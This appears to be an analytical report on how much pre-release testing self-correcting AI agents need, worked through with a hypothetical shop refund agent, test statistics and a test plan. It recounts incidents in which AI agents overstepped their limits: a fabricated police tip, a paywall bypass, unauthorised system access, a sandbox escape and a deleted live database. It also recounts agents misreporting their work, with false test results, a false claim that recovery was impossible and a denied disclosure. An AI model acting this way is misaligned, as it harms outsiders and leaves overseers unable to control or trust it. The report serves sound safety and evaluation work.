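Persistence is hard to distinguish from the recovery that developers want. An agent whose first source of data fails should look for another, and fault-injection experiments count this as success. But the agent may see a similar error whether a database is down or its owner has closed it. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V4 solved far more tasks once it could change the permissions on files it couldn't read. Anthropic's cases are evidence that agents also get around restrictions outside simulations, where the restrictions are set by someone else.

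The refund agent could work around a restriction without a second failed call. Suppose the payment tool rejects any payment above 100 and a customer is owed 120. The agent could send two payments of 60. The customer would get the right amount, and a test that compared the total with the order would pass, but the refund would have skipped the human approval that the limit was meant to trigger. A limit on the total refund per order would prevent this.

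A harness that keeps sending the agent back to work until it reaches the goal presumably gives it more chances to find a workaround. But these cases don't show that retry loops cause workarounds, because a model can find one in a single run without being restarted.

The best-known case apparently involved no obstacle. Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up witness account. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. Whoever wrote the instructions probably didn't anticipate that an ordinary form could mislead a murder investigation.

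Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police in October, and they found the tip in their records, marked as spam. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip never reached investigators because a spam filter caught it, not because of any safeguard in the test.

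A fault can do more damage the longer it goes undetected. A shop with 100,000 refunds a year handles nearly 20,000 in 72 days, so an agent that paid one refund in 1,000 twice would make about 20 double payments if nobody noticed for that long.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models. Turning off the internet protects outsiders but makes the tests less like actual use, because a simulated web contains only the situations its builders thought of. For example, a copy of the police form would have been harmless and just as informative, but the builders would have had to think of including it.

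### Finding and reporting incidents

About two weeks after Anthropic's report, Axios published details of another case, in which Claude obtained vote counts that the state of Georgia normally charges for. Claude was working on a statistics project inside Anthropic, and nobody had asked it to get around the fee. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026) adds that, according to Anthropic, Claude saw no individual voter records.

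Anthropic's own report had listed paywalled data as one of its four kinds of case. It left out the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but the omissions make it hard for outsiders to count incidents, because two accounts may describe the same one.

A company also has to find its incidents before it can report them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three such cases. The scan left out a set of runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth case when it scanned them. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

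Four cases in 481 million transcripts is not a useful failure rate, because many of those runs probably had no connection to an outside system. The first stage of the search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, based on signs of internet access and similar clues. By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of one security test. Neither figure is a good guide to a refund agent, which has different tools, instructions and safeguards.

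### A deleted database, repeated calls and lost context

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform where users instruct an agent to write software. The agent deleted his live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Much of the damage came from the agent's permissions. It could delete live data, and the freeze evidently didn't restrict its access. A script with the same access could have done as much harm with one wrong command. Replit later separated its databases and made restoring them safer, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. Those changes also protect against faulty scripts and careless people.

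The agent's output made the problem worse. It reportedly included false test results and fake data, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases. In a loop, invented test results can mislead every later step, because the agent or its user uses them to decide what to do next.

SFist (2025) reports that the agent also claimed recovery was impossible. Lemkin seems to have believed this, although The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included the database. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit did recover the data. The agent's false report could have kept the user from trying to restore it.

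It is harder to say whether a retry or an attempted repair led to the deletion. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own past action is weak evidence of the cause. The steps just before the deletion would be better evidence, ideally combined with rerunning the agent from those steps, as Shen and colleagues did with failed software runs.

Repeated actions, such as those in the framework reports that Zheng and colleagues collected, are easier to attribute to the loop. If an agent repeats a refund after the harness restores a checkpoint, the second payment wouldn't have happened without the restart, though a fixed key for each refund would also have prevented it.

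The harness can also make an agent worse without causing a dramatic failure. In early 2026, some users complained that the quality of Claude Code had dropped. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three product changes: a different default for how much the model reasons, an instruction to be less wordy, and a caching change that dropped the model's earlier reasoning. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected, which suggests that the harness caused the drop, not the model.

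The caching fault matters particularly for loops, because an agent that loses its earlier reasoning may repeat work or have no record of why it rejected an approach. Anthropic investigated the complaints for about a month before publishing its findings, and had fixed all three problems by 20 April. A business that tested its agent in January would have needed to test it again after each of these changes, even though the model had stayed the same.

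### How teams limit and test agents in use

Incident reports show what can go wrong, but they leave out the many agents that run without incident. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) analyses survey answers from people who build agents, covering 86 systems in use or in a pilot, as well as interviews with the teams behind 20 systems.

Most of these agents ran for only a few steps at a time, which limits how far errors can build up. Of the 60 systems with data on run length, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

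The teams also restricted what the agents could do. In 16 of the 20 cases studied through interviews, developers had set out the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one agent could explore freely, and it worked in a sandbox with automatic checks. Other agents could read a company's systems but not change them, or could only suggest actions for an engineer to carry out.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions of the agent. Some had little choice, because nobody had built suitable test tasks for their field and the results of the agent's work took a long time to appear. One team whose agent handled insurance approvals learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients.

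The survey asked how teams evaluated their agents and allowed more than one answer. People checked the output in 74% of systems, another model in 52%, and fixed rules in 42%. Teams answered this question for only 31 systems, so the margin of error on the 74% would be about 15 points even for a random sample.

All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge paired it with human review. Two of them sent experts the answers with low confidence scores and a random sample of those with high scores. The random sample is a sensible precaution because Kaddour and colleagues found that agents were overconfident about their own work. Such a sample would also let the shop estimate how many wrong refunds its checker accepts.

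Most of the interviewed teams managed without a benchmark, but people were checking much of the work and the agents had little freedom. This is evidence that supervision can replace some testing before release, but it gives no reason to think that an agent's self-correction can.

The sample also has limits. Many respondents came from the researchers' own networks and events, and Pan and colleagues caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The main results also leave out teams whose agents failed before reaching users. The study ended in November 2025, and agents may run for longer now that they can complete much longer tasks. However, the finding that a newer model could break an agent built around an older one is likely to last. Some teams kept the old model running alongside the new one for this reason.

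### Twice the output and no more reverts

The most favourable evidence from use comes from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) counted the pull requests (proposed code changes) made by 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

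| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Output more than doubled, and the share of changes that reverted an earlier one fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the agents' code had been badly broken, reverts would probably have risen sharply. He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, though they can't rule out slower or less visible harm.

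AI may account for only part of the extra output. He and colleagues estimated a gain of 46% by comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. The company gave its developers unlimited AI budgets and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest, so other companies may gain less.

The stable revert rate reflects the whole process, not just the agent's own loop. A developer chose the task and could correct the agent, automated checks and AI reviewers examined many of the changes, and people still reviewed two thirds of them. Any of these could have caught a mistake that the loop missed. The study also had no comparison group using the same agents with the loop switched off, so it can't isolate the loop's effect.

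A revert also requires someone to notice the fault. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and colleagues notice and revert half of them, so 2% of changes are reverted. If the faulty share rises to 6% but colleagues notice and revert only a third, the revert rate is still 2%. This could have happened at the company, because the number of changes grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Many reviewers coped by approving more changes without comment.

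Other evidence suggests that people are reviewing code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes at 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable use of AI, and the median gap in review rates between these and the AI-assisted changes was 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest. In the open-source projects in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes people made with AI were closed without explicit review.

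At the company studied by He and colleagues, by contrast, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same developer in the same month. All code there came to get less human review, so comparing AI-written changes with the others would understate the effect of reduced review.

The shop could test its loop more directly by randomly assigning refund requests to the same agent with or without the loop. The same people would approve payments in both groups without knowing which group a request came from. Someone would then check a random sample of refunds from each group against the ledger, because customers who were paid twice are unlikely to complain.

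## How much testing a self-correcting agent needs before release

The shop can compare live refunds with and without the loop only after release, so it must decide how much testing to do before then. Someone there may suggest that an agent needs less testing if it repairs its own mistakes.

### The case for testing less

In *Reflection pattern*, a guide from the automation company n8n, Dmitrievna (2026) argues that reflection helps an agent catch its errors, especially when there are clear standards for judging the output. One could then argue that some tests are wasted effort. If an order lookup times out 2% of the time and each try is independent, two retries leave about 8 requests in a million unanswered, so days of testing for timeouts would address a problem that almost no customer will have.

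A self-correcting agent also gets feedback in use that no test set contains. For example, a live ledger will reject a malformed order number even if nobody thought to test for one, and the agent can then correct it.

Staged release means giving an agent to a few users first, watching it closely and widening access if it behaves well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues for this from experience. The company let some staff use a model built to work alone for very long periods, the one that had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. In one case, it got around its sandbox to publish a result it had been told to post only on Slack.

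OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. In replays of a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the ones they missed were minor. This is modest evidence that the safeguards work, because a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour. The incidents themselves are good evidence that limited use can find faults that tests overlook.

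### The case against

OpenAI still calls evaluation before release "essential" and warns that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Earlier models gave up when they met the sandbox's restrictions, but the new model kept trying and found a way out after about an hour. A half-hour test would have ended before the escape, so more persistent agents may need longer tests.

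OpenAI also couldn't take back what the model had published. It closed the public post quickly, but other people had already read it and used the idea in their own work. The early release of a good idea did little harm, but OpenAI would have been just as unable to recall a customer's private details. Staged release limits how often such leaks happen but can't prevent the first one.

The loop also adds a component that can fail. Dmitrievna warns that an agent without a stopping rule may keep revising its answer after reaching the best version, and that a model reviewing its own work may reinforce facts it made up. In the experiments with failing tools, retries sent customers the same message twice and duplicated invoice records.

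A loop also changes the mix of failures. Suppose an agent without a loop fails on 100 of 1,000 requests, 60 with a visible error and 40 silently. Adding a loop repairs 50 of the visible failures and none of the silent ones, and it causes five double payments, which are also silent. Failures fall from 100 to 55, but 45 of those are now silent. Among the runs that look fine, the share that are wrong rises from 4.3% to 4.5%, so the shop has no more reason than before to trust an apparent success.

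### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the agent fails on a share p of requests, and the shop tests n requests drawn independently from the ones it expects. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Sixty runs without a failure give an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate, and 3,000 give a bound of 0.1%. The agent's actual failure rate may be far lower than the bound.

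| Bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate, in 100,000 refunds | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 60 | 95 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 300 | 475 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 30,000 | 47,500 |

A good agent can still fail a test through bad luck. An agent that fails on 0.01% of requests, one-tenth of a 0.1% limit, has only a 74% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure.

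Suppose the agent fails on 10% of requests without its self-correction loop. A test of 300 requests will produce about 30 failures, which is enough to measure the rate to within about 3.4 percentage points. If the loop cuts the rate to 0.1%, the same test will probably produce no failures, which would show only that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is as low as 0.1% takes ten times as many requests.

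However, improving an agent with a self-correction loop can reduce the testing it needs. If the shop will accept any failure rate below 5%, an agent that fails 4% of the time needs about 1,300 runs for an even chance of proving that it qualifies. If the loop lowers the failure rate to 0.5%, the agent has a 74% chance of proving it in 60 runs.

This is probably the strongest argument for testing less, but it holds only while the limit stays the same. A shop that adds a loop so that people can stop approving payments would want a lower limit, because nobody would catch the remaining mistakes.

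The bound covers only failures that the shop's check can detect. If the check catches a share d of all failures, the bound becomes 3/(dn), so 3,000 clean runs with a check that catches 80% support a bound of 0.125% instead of 0.1%. If the check doesn't cover double payments, no number of clean runs can show how rare they are.

Fault injection can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to study rare failures. Suppose a shop estimates from its logs that 1% of payments time out. To show that timeouts cause double payments in fewer than 0.1% of all requests, it needs to establish that the agent pays twice after fewer than 10% of timeouts. That takes about 30 clean runs with an injected timeout, compared with 3,000 ordinary ones. This reduction depends on the 1% estimate being right and on the injected timeouts resembling real ones.

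The runs must also resemble the requests that customers will make. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes. On six tasks written in Singapore, a model called Model B met every applicable safety condition in all 60 of its runs at the Singapore institute. The 3/n rule would put its rate of unsafe runs below 5%. On six tasks written in Korea, with the same harness, it met every applicable condition in only 33 of 55 runs. The first 60 runs were ten repeats of each of six tasks, so they gave little evidence of how the model would behave on other tasks.

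Some industries set error limits that testing alone could hardly confirm. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take three billion hours without such an error to demonstrate. Engineers in these fields also work out in advance how a system can fail, and they limit the damage a failure can do. The shop can limit damage too, by capping what the agent may pay.

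### What developers and public institutes ask for

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage.

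These documents concern OpenAI's own models, so a shop that builds a refund agent on one of those models still has to examine its own harness. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act, deals with catastrophic and systemic risks, not errors such as refunding a kettle twice.

Anthropic's guidance is closer to the shop's problem. Anthropic treats an agent as a model plus its harness, so a test of the agent includes its loop, but a single score for the pair won't show what the loop contributes. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, since early changes tend to have large effects that a small test can detect. That is sensible for development, but even 50 runs without a failure support an upper bound of only 6% on the failure rate.

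The guidance also recommends a reference solution for every task, to prove that the task is solvable and that the grader works. If a leading model fails a task on all of many tries, Anthropic considers a flaw in the task more likely than a weakness in the model.

The joint institute test is closest to the shop's case because one of its 12 tasks was a refund. The customer's record had an internal risk flag, so the agent had to pass the request to a supervisor without telling the customer about the flag. In one run, the agent noted both rules but listed the flag in its message to the customer. It then reported that it had not revealed the flag, and a check of the ledger alone would have missed both the disclosure and the false report.

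Baek and colleagues also found faults in the tests themselves. One agent couldn't open a booking site, decided it was in a test, and made up a reservation. In another run, the agent said it couldn't verify a booking, and the model playing the customer made up details, which the agent then relied on. A loop that treats the customer's reply as outside feedback would have accepted this false information.

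All the agents ran in length-limited ReAct loops, but the institutes didn't compare results with and without a loop. They also excluded runs that exceeded the limit, although a run that doesn't stop is one of the failures a test of a looping agent should look for. On the Korean tasks at the Singapore institute, Model C completed 34 of 52 scored runs correctly, or 65%. Counting the eight excluded runs as failures lowers this to 57%.

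The steps in Singapore's government framework for agents, described earlier, suit self-correcting agents as well as any others, but teams have to work out for themselves how to test the self-correction loop.

### A test plan for the refund agent

The plan below takes about 1,200 runs in a copy of the shop's systems. Its numbers are a suggestion for an agent that handles small payments, and larger payments would justify more runs.

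| Test | Runs | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| 300 different past requests, each with a single attempt, with the loop, and with fresh attempts on the loop's budget | 900 | The loop beats fresh attempts, and its remaining errors are ones the shop can accept |
| Payment faults: a timeout after payment, a ledger that updates late, and a crash followed by a restore | 180 (60 of each) | No double payments |
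| Incomplete order histories | 60 | No refund based on missing data |
| Requests the agent can't complete | 60 | The agent stops within its limits and hands over with a true report |

About a third of the past requests should be ones the agent ought to refuse or pass to a person. A test with only valid refund requests would favour an agent that pays everyone.

The fresh attempts get as many tokens per request as the loop uses, and the harness keeps the first draft that passes the same check. These attempts should only draft the refund. Comparing the loop with a single attempt on the same requests also shows which results the loop changed. If the loop succeeds on 24 requests that the single attempt failed, but fails on 6 that the single attempt got right, the success rate rises by 6 points, and someone should read those 6 failures before release. Some of these changes will be due to chance,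 so the shop might rerun the requests where the results differ.

The harness should enforce limits on attempts, time and the total refunded per order, instead of relying on the model to track them. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues allowed one retry per operation. Their checker could return "true", "false" or "unknown", and "unknown" is useful when a ledger updates late. If the result stays "unknown" after a payment, the shop could call in a person.

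To catch double payments, the test should count the payments for each approved refund. Sixty runs with the same fault and no double payments put the chance of one after that fault below about 5%. If the fault affects 1% of requests, there would be at most about 50 double payments in 100,000 refunds. A key that the harness stores for each refund should make that number much lower, and the same runs would test whether the key works.

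A script that the agent can't read or change should check the final state by comparing the ledger, the payment service's records and the messages sent with what the policy required. It should run once, after the loop has ended. Tests should also cover rules about the steps along the way, such as checking the customer's identity before paying. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* describes one such test, which fails a weather agent if it answers without searching for the current weather. Someone should read a sample of the runs that passed, too.

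The shop should set its conditions for release before it sees any results. If the agent pays twice and a developer fixes the fault, the count of clean runs for that test restarts from zero. Otherwise the shop could keep making changes until it got a lucky result. The shop then adds the failed case to a regression suite, a set of tasks that the agent should nearly always pass and that the shop reruns after every change.

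Changes to the harness matter as much as changes to the model. On the same six Singapore tasks, Model B was fully correct and safe in 35 of 60 runs in one institute's set-up and 21 of 60 in the other's. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how an Anthropic employee, Buleandra, saw what looked like a large improvement in a newer model. The newer model limited the size of its database queries, which let it avoid a defect in the harness. Once Buleandra repaired the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

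A regression suite of 300 tasks has a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure if a change raises the failure rate to 1%. If the rate rises only to 0.2%, the chance is 45%. The shop should therefore rerun the payment-fault tests as well, because the regression suite could easily miss a small rise in double payments.

### What can wait for staged release

Testing can move to staged release when the shop would notice a mistake quickly, could correct it, and could tolerate the harm in the meantime. This applies to the tone of messages, unusual requests and the frequency of real timeouts. The shop will probably learn more about these from limited use than from a simulation.

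The agent can start by drafting refunds while staff make the payments. At 100,000 requests a year, this gives the shop 3,000 real cases in about 11 days. Staff should decide a random sample of cases before they see the drafts, or they may simply approve what the agent proposes. Drafting can't test what the agent does after a payment times out, because the agent makes no payments.

The shop might then let the agent pay refunds of up to 20 on 5% of requests, or about 96 a week. If a fault made the agent pay each refund twice for a week before anyone noticed, the shop would lose at most 1,920. If the fault went unnoticed for 72 days, as the false police tip in Anthropic's October 2026 report did, the loss could reach about 20,000. The loss therefore depends as much on how quickly the shop finds a fault as on how many customers it starts with.

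The shop has to test for double payments and check the payment limits, access to private data and stop rules before it gives the agent the permissions each test covers. It also has to test the monitor and the pause switch beforehand, since the rest of the staged release depends on them. The shop can plant a few wrong refunds in the copy of its systems, see how long the monitor takes to flag them, and check that pausing the agent also stops any retries already waiting to run.
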